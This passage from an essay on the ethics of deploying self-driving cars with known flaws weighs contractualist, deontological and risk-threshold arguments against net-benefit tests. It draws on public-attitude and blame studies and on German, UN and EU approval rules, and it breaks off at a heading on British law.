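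The philosopher Johann Frick prefers an ex ante version, in which people judge a policy by the chances it gives them beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains it with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. If a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the riskier vaccine is worth more to every child:

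0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99, compared with 8

Frick would choose it, although about 1,000 children would die. The ex post version would choose paralysis for all of them.

Frick's reasoning supports deployment in the city. Suppose the city has a million residents who share the risk equally. Each has a 5.5 in 100,000 chance of dying on the roads that year if the city deploys at once, and a 7.5 in 100,000 chance if it waits. The city can tell every resident, including the five the flaw will kill, that deployment was in their interest. The fourth premise is about benefits to *other* people, so it does not apply when the people in danger also benefit.

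Suikkanen proposes a compromise that lets people object both to the harm they suffer and to the risk they lived under. This also seems to favour deployment, because some people die under either policy but waiting exposes everyone to more risk.

The argument fails if the risk is not shared equally. In another of Koopman's hypothetical cases, robotaxis triple the danger to pedestrians but eliminate all other road deaths. About 22,600 pedestrians would die each year. Total deaths would still fall by more than 40 percent, but the change would not be in the interest of a person who always walks. In the school-crossing case, 10,000 deaths among roughly 50 million American schoolchildren would be 20 in 100,000 a year, compared with 12 in 100,000 for the average American on today's roads.

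Under Frick's theory, that fleet would therefore be unacceptable because it makes the roads more dangerous for children, even if nobody had identified the flaw. But this result depends on the period considered. Over 13 years of school, a child's risk would add up to 260 in 100,000. Over 80 years on today's roads, the average risk adds up to about 960 in 100,000, so a newborn might still expect to be better off with the fleet.

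The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override that right only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. A 2020 European Commission report on automated vehicles recommends that no category of road user should face more danger than before, even if total harm falls.

The result of Hansson's test also depends on the alternative. Everyone benefits from the city's flawed machine if the alternative is human drivers. Once a repaired machine is ready for the road, nobody benefits from deploying the flawed one instead, so the case for refusing to deploy it becomes much stronger.

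### Not knowing who will be hurt

Rüger objects that ex ante contractualism gives too much weight to ignorance. In his example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of stronger glass. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, permanently disfiguring those hostages. Rüger values a healthy life at 10 and a disfigured one at 9.5.

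If everyone can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists would save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in her place. The expected loss for each hostage is then

Shoot the ordinary box: 10 × 1/26 ≈ 0.38

Shoot the other boxes: 0.5 × 25/26 ≈ 0.48

Ex ante contractualism now lets Zeta die. Rüger cannot see why covering the glass should make any difference.

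Suppose a car often fails to recognise people who use a certain kind of wheelchair. If the maker knows only that its car misses about one pedestrian in 10,000, it can claim that the risk is spread evenly. Once it learns whom the car misses, it can no longer justify that risk to wheelchair users. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a version of contractualism in which a person's complaint is weaker only if the objective risk is low, not because nobody knows who will be hurt. On that view, the wheelchair users' complaint would be just as strong before the maker investigated.

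Frick partly answers objections of this kind by requiring each stage of a policy to be justifiable to everyone at the time. The philosopher Frances Kamm describes a town that lets its ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. She accepts this policy but rejects building an ambulance so that it cannot brake for a pedestrian when braking would kill five patients inside. At that moment, the risk is no longer in the pedestrian's interest.

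A maker's knowledge can become more specific in a similar way. At release, the maker may know only that a flaw will kill a few people somewhere in the country. If it later learns that its cars run the light at a particular school crossing every morning, it can no longer rely on the argument that release was in everyone's interest at the start. It should keep the cars away from that crossing, which would lead to few extra deaths because the rest of the fleet could keep running.

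*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism also cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities deserve compensation. If a policy was in a victim's interest when it was adopted, the theory gives that person little ground for complaint. A supporter of early release who relies on this theory and also wants the maker to pay its victims therefore needs another reason for the payment.

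### Absolute rules and small probabilities

The absolute form of the design standard works badly when harm is only probable. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three ways to apply absolute rules to such cases and finds a problem with each.

If the rule forbade any chance of harm, nobody could sell a car, because almost every imperfection in one could contribute to a death. The rule would never forbid anything if it applied only when harm is certain, because no flaw is certain to kill.

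The remaining option is a threshold. Suppose a maker may not leave in a flaw that has more than a 10 percent chance of killing somebody in a year. Two independent flaws with a 9 percent chance each would pass separately, but the chance that at least one of them kills is

1 − 0.91² ≈ 17 percent

If the threshold applies to the car as a whole, the maker may leave in either flaw but not both, even though neither affects the other. If it applies to each flaw separately, a car with 20 such flaws passes, despite an 85 percent chance that at least one of them kills somebody. A maker could also get a serious flaw approved by describing it as several smaller ones.

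The threshold must also specify whether it applies to a single trip or to a whole fleet. A flaw that kills one person per billion miles has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing anyone on a ten-mile trip. In a fleet that drives five billion miles a year, it is more than 99 percent likely to kill at least one person each year. The same threshold could therefore allow the flaw if applied to each trip but forbid it if applied to the fleet.

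Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend thresholds in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* by arguing that moral constraints protect individuals, so risks to different people need not be added together. This removes the contradiction, but the design standard would then forbid little. In a city of a million, each resident has only a 5 in a million chance of being killed by the flaw before it is repaired, and a threshold for individuals would probably allow that.

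*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes a different solution, meant for rules that AI systems would follow. It rounds the expected violation of a duty, so that very small risks count as zero and the decision can rest on the benefits. If a car maker rounded to the nearest whole death, it could ignore a flaw expected to kill 0.4 people a year but not one expected to kill 0.6. To stop people from splitting a large risk into small ones, Barrington suggests stricter rounding for those who have already taken some risk. A car maker would then have to keep a running total for all its known flaws, which is close to setting a limit on the total harm they cause.

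*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) concludes that without an adequate threshold, the problem of paralysis seems to defeat any right against being put at risk. The second premise mostly avoids this problem by requiring only repairs at reasonable cost, much as ALARP does. A maker could then leave in a one-in-a-billion flaw that would be very expensive to remove. But the rule is no longer absolute, and its supporters have to say what cost is reasonable, taking into account the lives lost by waiting.

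### A reason not to look for flaws

If only known flaws can stop a release, a maker may prefer not to find any. Koopman describes a similar gap in American car recalls. These depend on somebody identifying a specific dangerous behaviour, so the car with the worst crash rate on the road can count as safe if nobody finds a pattern in its crashes.

Suppose a search for flaws costs £2 million and has a 50 percent chance of finding one that would force the maker to stop its fleet, at a cost of £40 million. The expected cost of searching is £22 million. If the maker doesn't search, a regulator has a 20 percent chance of discovering the flaw, if there is one, so the maker has a 10 percent chance of being caught. Leaving aside the cost of any crashes, searching saves money only if being caught would cost more than £220 million.

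The obvious reply is to extend the first premise to flaws that a maker would have found with reasonable care. Victims have good reason to demand this, because refusing to look for flaws is itself a failure to take precautions. But the extended rule is harder to apply, because a regulator must judge what the maker would have found if it had looked.

A milder response to discovered flaws would also encourage makers to look for them. If the maker only had to keep its cars out of the dangerous situation until the repair was ready, at a cost of £5 million instead of £40 million, the expected cost of looking would fall to £4.5 million. A penalty of just over £45 million would then be enough to make looking worthwhile. A strict ban on every known flaw can therefore make roads less safe by discouraging makers from looking for flaws.

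A net-benefit threshold does not solve this problem. A maker that easily passes it has no regulatory reason to look for flaws either.

### Repairs that cause new crashes

Removing a flaw can also create another. Menon and Alexander give the example of a car that fails to detect some objects. Engineers can make its software more sensitive, but the car may then brake for objects that are not there, and other vehicles may hit it.

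Suppose a repair prevents ten pedestrian deaths a year but causes four deaths in rear-end crashes. The maker should probably still install it. If the repair caused twelve deaths, the maker could not reasonably remove the flaw, and the second premise would be false. Supporters of the design standard therefore have to count deaths to find out whether their rule applies.

Comparing total deaths does not settle every choice. If the repair caused exactly ten deaths, the maker would have to decide whether pedestrians or people in cars should bear the risk. Menon and Alexander point out that several designs can reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) while distributing it differently, and they want makers to explain their choice publicly.

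A hurried repair can be worse than the flaw. Koopman and Widen warn that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the maker withdraws it. If a repair had a 10 percent chance of introducing a fault that killed 60 people, it would cause six deaths on average, more than the five the city's flaw causes in six months. Some of the delay required by the design standard is therefore useful for testing the repair. But this is a reason to delay the update, and the existing machine could keep running during the tests.

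### Every complex system has known flaws

A rule requiring makers to fix every known flaw might never allow a release. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that deployed automated vehicles still fail mainly through errors in perceiving and classifying objects. Engineers know in general terms that such errors will happen, and they will have traced some to particular causes.

Koopman's answer is "satisficing", a term from the economist Herbert Simon. An engineer sets a minimum for each safety concern and accepts any design that meets them all, rather than pursuing the best possible design. Koopman's minimum for defects is that the car has none serious enough to lead to a recall. Minor faults can therefore remain, but a car with a serious fault fails even if it far exceeds the other minimums.

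Human driving would fail that test too. Koopman notes that the industry presents drunk and distracted driving as known dangers that computers avoid. Governments could reduce drunk driving by fitting every car with a lock that tests the driver's breath, but most have chosen not to. A city that waits for the AI's flaw to be fixed continues to rely on human drivers, who are also unfit for the road by that standard.

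Supporters of the design standard can reply that the maker would cause the deaths from its flaw but would only fail to prevent the deaths caused by drunk drivers. This reply holds only if causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. It also works better for a company than for a government, because a government licenses both human and automated drivers.

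## Whether a death caused by a machine is worse than one caused by human error

Some people think that any death caused by a machine is worse than one caused by a driver's mistake, even if nobody knew of a flaw. If they are right, an automated fleet has to do more than kill fewer people than human drivers do. Suppose each death a machine causes counts as v deaths caused by human drivers. With k = 1, the net-benefit threshold becomes

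v × H(machine) < H(human)

This is the same as the original test with k = 1/v. Someone who thinks a death caused by a machine is four times as bad as one caused by human error should therefore want machines to be four times as safe as people. The 10 percent margin that RAND's researchers proposed corresponds to treating a machine-caused death as about 1.1 times as bad.

Giving extra weight to all machine-caused deaths does little to support the design standard. In the city with 100 road deaths a year, deploying at once leads to 55 deaths in the first year, all caused by the machine. Waiting six months for the repair leads to 50 deaths caused by people and 25 by the machine. If a machine-caused death counts v times as much as one caused by a person, the weighted totals are 55v for deploying at once, 50 + 25v for waiting, and 100 if people keep driving.

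| Weight v | Policy with the lowest weighted total |
|---|---|
| Below 1.67 | Deploy now, repair later |
| Between 1.67 and 2 | Wait for the repair, then deploy |
| Above 2 | Keep human drivers |

Someone who gives a death caused by a machine three times the weight of one caused by human error should oppose the repaired machine as well as the flawed one. Only a narrow range of weights favours the six-month wait, so supporters of the design standard still need their separate argument that the maker knew about the flaw.

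### Killing and letting die

Many philosophers think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. Philippa Foot illustrated the difference with two rescues. In the first, a driver can save five people from a rising tide only by leaving another person to die elsewhere. In the second, the driver can reach the five only by running over a person trapped on the road. Most people think the driver may save the five in the first case but not in the second, although five people live and one dies in both.

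A regulator that delays a dangerous car seems to be in the position of the first driver, and a maker that releases it seems to be in the position of the second. If the comparison holds, the weight must be above 5, because saving five people does not justify killing one.

A drunk driver who fatally hits a pedestrian has killed that person, not merely let them die, so the distinction between killing and letting die gives no reason to think that this death is less bad than one caused by a computer. The distinction concerns what each agent may do, so it constrains a manufacturer more than a regulator, which licenses both human and computer drivers.

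A regulator that forbids a willing company to offer a safer car also does more than stand by. It is closer to someone who holds back a lifeguard, which most people would consider more than just letting swimmers drown. The comparison is imperfect because the safer car would occasionally kill someone who would otherwise have lived.

Foot's trapped man also gains nothing from the rescue that kills him, whereas each resident of the city faces a lower risk of death if the machine takes over. The distinction therefore matters most when a machine makes the roads more dangerous for one group, such as pedestrians, to protect another. The maker could then owe that group more than counting its deaths equally with everyone else's. If everyone's risk falls, it is hard to see why a death caused by the machine should have a weight much above 1.

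### Choices made in advance

A driver has a fraction of a second to react, while engineers can spend months deciding how a car should behave. We therefore excuse a driver who swerves the wrong way in a panic but expect more of a company that had time to test its software.

However, engineers rarely choose who will die. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends (2020) explain that self-driving cars depend on machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples. Engineers influence the car's behaviour by choosing those examples, and a choice that helps the car handle one situation can make it handle another worse. If they include many examples of unavoidable crashes, the car may handle those better but drive less safely the rest of the time.

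Suppose one set of training examples produces a fleet that kills 40 people a year in ordinary driving and 4 in unavoidable crashes. Another set, with more examples of unavoidable crashes, produces a fleet that kills 50 and 2, respectively. The first fleet kills eight fewer people a year, although it may sometimes steer into a larger group when it could have hit a smaller one. Basl and Behrends point out that this behavior may result from a sincere attempt to save as many lives as possible, though it looks monstrous if we imagine an engineer choosing it for a particular street.

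Many human errors also begin with a calm decision. People decide to drive to a bar, or to keep their phone within reach, long before they crash. A regulator who decides to delay deployment has as much time to think as the engineers do. Having time to think therefore justifies a stricter standard of care and heavier penalties for carelessness, but it doesn't make the death worse.

### Who answers for a death

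The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they control it. Matthias argued that a machine that learns can behave in ways neither of them could have predicted, so it would be unfair to blame them. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. He argued that if one committed an atrocity, nobody could fairly blame the programmer or the commanding officer, and punishing the weapon would make no sense. He thought a just war requires somebody to be answerable for the killing, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

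Sparrow's argument concerns deliberate killing and is hard to apply to road deaths. When a driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and hits a pedestrian, nobody is to blame. Few people would call that death worse than one caused by a drunk driver, and many would call it less bad. If the lack of a culprit doesn't make a death worse when the driver is a person, it is unclear why it should when the driver is a computer.

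The responsibility gap is also smallest when the maker knows about the flaw. If engineers have traced a fault and managers release the car anyway, particular people made that decision and can be held responsible for it. A critic therefore cannot consistently claim that the maker knew what would cause a death and that nobody is responsible for it.

In 2015, Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin worried that makers might stop developing life-saving automated cars if they had to bear the whole cost of crashes. They also thought it would be unfair to blame a passenger who had no chance to intervene. They suggested that users of these cars share responsibility for the risk they jointly create and pay for it through a tax or compulsory insurance.

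This would compensate victims, but it would not give a grieving family an explanation or an apology. Families need these, which is a good reason to make companies investigate every death and publish what they find. Raising v would not help the families, because it would keep more cars off the road without making anyone answer for the crashes that still happened.

### Repeated faults and company profits

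One fault can kill people in every city where a fleet operates. That makes the fault worse, but the machine's total harm, H, already includes each of those deaths, so giving them extra weight because the fault recurs would count the repetition twice.

The case for extra weight is stronger when many people die at once, since a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and devastate a whole community. Suppose a fleet kills 50 people a year in separate crashes, and each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that a bad update kills another 200. The expected total is 52 deaths a year. Counting deaths in a disaster double raises it to 54, the same as counting each of the fleet's deaths as about 1.04. The same extra weight should apply to a bus crash or a collapsed bridge, whoever is at fault.

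Cars in a fleet can fail together. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses. Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than remote staff could answer them, and several cars stopped at the same dark junctions. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions without working signals, and nobody was hurt. This is reassuring about crashes, but stopped cars could still delay an ambulance.

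Profit does not seem to make a death worse, though some critics object that a company profits from the cars that kill people. If it did, a city could make the same crashes less bad by running the same cars at a loss. Drivers also benefit from the risks they impose, as do the companies that sell them cars and alcohol.

Profit matters in another way, because it gives a company a motive to spend less on safety and to exaggerate its record. Heavy damages can remove the motive to skimp on safety, and independent checks can expose exaggeration. A regulator that cannot check the figures may reasonably demand a larger safety margin to allow for error in the estimate of deaths, but this does not imply that the deaths are worse.

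### When human driving becomes the wrong choice

The simplest argument against giving extra weight to deaths caused by machines is that the victim loses the same thing either way. A pedestrian who could choose between a 1 in 10,000 risk of death from human drivers and a 1 in 20,000 risk from machines would have good reason to choose the machines. A regulator that counted a death caused by a machine as more than twice as bad (v above 2) would make the opposite choice on that person's behalf.

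Bhargava and Berkey argue in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* that it will become wrong for people to drive if automated cars are as easy to obtain as ordinary cars, cost about as much, serve people's purposes as well, and put others at less risk. They mean cars that can drive anywhere without human attention.

Bhargava and Berkey begin their argument with drunk drivers, who do wrong because they put others at significantly higher risk when they could reach the same place more safely, with little extra burden, by waiting or finding a sober driver. They generalize that nobody may use a significantly riskier means to an end if a safer one is available, works about as well and is at most modestly more burdensome. Once safe automated cars are available, driving yourself is the riskier means. Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard had already suggested in 2017 that a "human driver will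 be the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", but Bhargava and Berkey give a fuller argument.

Bhargava and Berkey accept that people who love driving would lose a pleasure, but they reply that people who give up drinking before they drive lose one too, and that enthusiasts could still use racetracks. Their principle does not oblige everyone to take buses, which are already safer than cars but often slower and less convenient. It also allows people who already own an ordinary car to keep driving it if switching would cost much more. Bhargava and Berkey would therefore ban sales of new ordinary cars for public roads before banning human driving, and they compare the ban to compulsory vaccination.

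No current service meets their conditions. Waymo's cars work only in certain cities, and most people cannot buy a driverless car. Similar reasoning might still apply to a passenger in Phoenix who can choose between a Waymo car and a human-driven taxi at the same price.

The argument also depends on who is driving. Goodall's sober and attentive "model driver" crashes about a third less than average. If that driver switched to a machine only 10 percent safer than average, their crashes would increase by more than a third, so under the principle they should keep driving. With Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes, however, even someone who had half as many injury crashes as the average driver would have almost three times as many as the machine.

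Bhargava and Berkey's principle can also apply to the maker. They think that even a 5 or 10 percent increase in risk to a large population is significant. The city's unrepaired machine kills 60 people a year and the repaired one 50, so the unrepaired machine is 20 percent more dangerous. Under the principle, the maker must therefore install the repair once it is ready. Until then, the only alternative is human driving, which kills 100, so the maker need not wait for the repair before deploying the machine.

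### How much safer people want machines to be

Surveys find that people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) estimates that they must be four to five times as safe to be tolerable, and about a hundred times as safe to be broadly accepted. Of the 499 people surveyed in China, about half rated the risks of human driving and the rest rated the risks of self-driving cars, so no respondent compared the two directly.

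In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Interviewers approached them in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. Participants said whether they would accept various levels of risk, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. The researchers then estimated the level that half of each group would accept.

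| Road deaths per million people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 85 | 188 |
| Rate half would accept from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Rate half would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Half of the Korean participants would accept self-driving cars only if they were about 38 times as safe as the country's roads, and half of the Chinese participants only if they were 376 times as safe. By the same measure, human drivers would also have to become about 8 times as safe in South Korea and 90 times as safe in China. Participants therefore required self-driving cars to be 4.5 times as safe as human drivers would have to become in South Korea, and 4.2 times as safe in China.

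The hundredfold figure is therefore a poor measure of how much worse people think machine-caused deaths are, because most of it reflects a wish for safer roads in general. Goodall found inaccurate American crash rates in the Chinese survey. These could distort the comparison with actual roads, but they matter less for the fourfold to fivefold ratio, which compares two groups of participants.

Liu, Wang and Vincent tested that ratio in another way. They asked Korean students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, both with average safety. On a ten-point scale, willingness to ride averaged 6.1 for the human driver and 4.6 for the self-driving car. Another 120 Koreans rated a self-driving taxi described as five times as safe as the average driver. Their willingness averaged 5.6, which did not differ significantly from the rating for the human driver, although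 they still felt more fear. The result is consistent with a factor of five, but the researchers did not test factors of three or ten, and the participants were mostly young.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) studied two possible causes of these demands in 4,566 Americans. One is that most people think they drive better than average, so a machine slightly safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than their own driving. The other is "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person.

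In one survey, only 11 percent of participants said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. The median participant thought 66 percent of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. That question did not let people rate themselves below average, so a second survey asked how they ranked for safety among American drivers. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76 percent of them.

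In the third study, an experiment, the researchers told half of the participants that people tend to overrate themselves. These participants ranked their own driving about 12 percentile points lower than the other half ranked theirs. They also became less demanding of human taxi drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly. Slotkin blames the slow acceptance of automated cars on people's illusion that they are above-average drivers. This experiment suggests that correcting the illusion would not be enough to speed up acceptance.

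On average, participants in the experiment would ride in a self-driving car only if it was safer than 79 percent of drivers, and with a human stranger only if that person was safer than 68 percent. Much of the apparent hostility to machines is therefore caution about handing over control to anyone.

A requirement that a machine rank among the very safest drivers can also be impossible to meet. Goodall notes that many drivers never crash in their lives. A machine that had to match the safest 1 percent might therefore never be allowed a single crash.

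### Blame for the same crash

Researchers have also looked for an asymmetry by describing the same crash with a human or a computer driving and asking participants who is to blame. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, used invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and each could be a person or a machine.

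When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake. In the first study, with 786 people, a mistake raised a driver's blame by about 64 points on a 100-point scale. Whether the driver was human made no reliable difference.

When both drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. The machine received less blame when it shared control with a person. In the second study, it scored 76 in a fully automated car and 60 with a human backup. The extra blame for humans varied greatly between studies and was less than 3 points in the largest, which had 2,000 participants.

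In other experiments, people blamed machines more. For *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues gave 2,647 people accounts of accidents. When the accounts left out the details, participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers. They may have assumed that a machine could easily have prevented the crash, since an important factor in their judgements was how much effort prevention would have taken.

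In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues asked British participants about cars that crossed white lines to avoid a hazard or keep traffic moving. Participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers when crossing the line was illegal. When it was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was. The researchers had expected people to find rule-breaking especially strange in a machine, and so to imagine more readily that it should have acted differently. Studies generally find that people blame machines more, but the researchers cite exceptions, including *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* by Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023).

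Even studies of cars with shared control disagree. A study in *Risk Analysis* found that people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human driver, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. These results give regulators no stable ratio for weighing a death caused by a machine against one caused by human error. People respond to who made the mistake, how easily someone could have prevented it, and whether a human was there to share the blame.

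People also have little trouble finding somebody to hold responsible. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants judged cases in which cars hit pedestrians. When the car was fully autonomous, they assigned little blame to the user but a great deal to the manufacturer and the government. Matthias could reply that this blame is unfair. But if people hold the government responsible for machines it has allowed, officials may find it safer for themselves to delay approval, even when more people die as a result.

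### Distrust, betrayal and moral weight

Recent surveys show that many people remain wary of driverless cars. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. Most doubted driverless taxis were safe, and only 5 percent had used one in the period the survey covered (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73 percent uneasy about driverless cars. Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, reports that Americans may be becoming more open to the technology, though many are not ready to give up driving completely.

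People may give these answers because they doubt that the machines are safe, rather than because they think machine-caused deaths are worse. Liu, Wang and Vincent found that lower trust explained why participants were less willing to accept the risk of a self-driving car, even though the researchers had told them it was as safe as an average driver. Fear helped to explain why participants were less willing to ride in one, but not why they were less willing to accept the risk.

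Distrust alone could produce a factor of four or five. Suppose somebody hears that a car is as safe as the average driver but thinks there is an even chance that it is really eight times as dangerous. The expected risk, relative to an average driver, is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.5

This person would want the claimed safety to be 4.5 times better while giving every death the same weight. That is a sensible response to a new machine that nobody has tested for long, but the demand should shrink as evidence accumulates. Londoners seem to expect such progress. Most feel uncomfortable with self-driving cars, yet they tend to believe that the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*

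A dislike of betrayal, meaning harm from something that is supposed to protect you, is harder to explain as doubt about the figures. Shariff and colleagues describe research by Koehler and Gershoff, who found that people wanted to award higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. They also preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of failing to one with a 1 percent chance of failing and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm.

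Suppose 10,000 people take one of these vaccines, all of them are exposed to the disease, and harm from the vaccine is as bad as harm from the disease. With the first vaccine, 200 people fall ill. With the second, 100 fall ill and the vaccine harms one more. Anyone who prefers the first must count one person harmed by the vaccine at least as heavily as 100 people harmed by the disease. If only one person in ten is exposed, they must still count that person at least as heavily as 10 people harmed by the disease.

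People may make that choice for themselves, but a regulator who made it for all 10,000 would leave 99 more people ill or injured so that none of the harm came from the vaccine. Shariff and colleagues suggest that carmakers who promise safety provoke the same feeling of betrayal when their cars kill somebody. The promise is a good reason to punish a company that misled the public, but it does not justify letting more people die to avoid that feeling.

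The surveys also mostly measure whether people would ride in these cars, not whether they think the cars should be on the road. Nervous passengers can refuse to get in, and protecting that choice doesn't require a national safety threshold. Pedestrians cannot opt out, but their concern is whether the cars are more likely than human drivers to hit them.

Even if a regulator applied the surveys' factor of four to five and counted each injury crash involving a self-driving car as that many times worse than one involving a human driver, Waymo's injury record would still be better, because human drivers would have had about 5.6 times as many injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo's record is still too short to make this comparison for deaths alone.

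The public's concern about accountability is easier to defend. A June 2026 poll found that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies (Ardary, 2026, *Poll: Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards*). Someone can want both and still believe that a road death is equally bad whether a person or a machine was driving.

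## Which test vehicle law applies

Lawmakers mostly use total harm to decide whether automated cars may go on the road, and particular flaws to decide whether a manufacturer must repair or withdraw a car. European and British authorities approve a vehicle before it may drive itself, so they have to decide in advance how safe it must be. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator usually acts only after something has gone wrong.

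### Germany's positive balance of risks

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) gave the German transport minister 20 rules. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the 14-member commission, which included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The second rule makes a positive balance of risks a condition of licensing. Meeting that condition may not be enough, because the same rule puts the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations".

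The third rule allows risks that technology cannot remove, provided the balance is positive. Under the fifth, which covers avoidable risks, makers should prevent accidents "wherever this is practically possible". They can do so with better sensors and brakes, with warning signals, or by limiting where the car drives. In effect, the three rules together require a net benefit and also require makers to fix design flaws unless the repair is impractical.

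These rules do not clearly settle the case of the city with 100 road deaths a year. Its engineers cannot repair the known flaw for six months, and it is debatable whether the flaw counts as unavoidable until then. Two other rules support deployment. Under the sixth, introducing automated driving may be "socially and ethically mandated" if it can reduce harm. The eleventh requires makers to monitor their delivered systems and improve them where possible and reasonable, so the commission expected cars with room for improvement to be on the road. On the most natural reading, the city may deploy the cars if it cannot keep them away from the danger, and the maker must install the repair once it is ready.

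The ninth rule, on unavoidable accidents, forbids offsetting victims against one another. It also forbids those who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved, so a car may not, for instance, save its passengers by swerving into a bystander. But the rule concerns single emergencies and does not readily extend to a fleet that changes who dies on the roads over a year, as every automated fleet does. Koopman's robotaxis, which triple the danger to pedestrians, conflict more clearly with the fifth rule, which calls for as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

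The commission's rules had no legal force, but Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits the report with helping to pave the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. The regulation that implements the Act is much less coherent than the report. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, find three incompatible tests in it:

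- The vehicle must not endanger life and limb, and the authority must revoke the permit if it cannot rule out such a hazard.
- In its approved area, the vehicle must not add significant danger beyond the risk typical of local traffic.
- The maker's tests must be suitable for showing that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones.

With 60 deaths against 100, the city's machine would pass both comparisons with human driving. It would fail the absolute wording, as would a machine that killed one person a year. Read literally, that wording is stricter than any design standard because it doesn't allow for dangers that nobody can remove. A fleet exactly as safe as local drivers would pass the second test and fail the third. Nolte and colleagues warn that makers may need court rulings to find out what the regulation requires.

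### UN and EU approval rules

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves but can prompt a human to take over. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that need no human driver in the conditions they are designed for. Under both, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker can sell it, and the maker must show that the vehicle type is free from "unreasonable risk".

Engineers usually apply that phrase to one feature or behaviour at a time. Both regulations, however, define risk as unreasonable if its overall level, for the people in the car and other road users, is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". This is a net-benefit threshold with a careful driver as the baseline, except that a vehicle also passes if its risk only equals that driver's. If careful drivers cause a third fewer deaths than average, as Goodall's model driver causes a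 third fewer crashes, the limit in the city would be about 67 deaths a year, and the unrepaired machine, with 60, would be within it.

Regulation 157 also contains a test for individual crashes. The system must avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, with a competent human driver as the guide to what is preventable. A car that ran into the back half of an articulated bus would probably fail, even if it rarely crashed otherwise, because an attentive person would have stopped. Nolte and colleagues report that the EU regulation does not apply this concept throughout. Cars with a human on standby therefore face a more explicit crash-by-crash test than cars with nobody at the wheel.

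Unlike Regulation 157, the EU regulation ties its acceptance criteria to the operating domain. Without that link, a maker could compare a car that drives only on safe motorways against careful human drivers on all roads. Neither regulation specifies how an authority should treat concerns that accident statistics leave out, such as a shift of risk from passengers to pedestrians.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving was awaiting adoption in June 2026. In its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), Britain's Department for Transport expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if adopted. The regulation would again require vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Makers would also need a safety management system and a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe.

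### Britain's careful and competent driver

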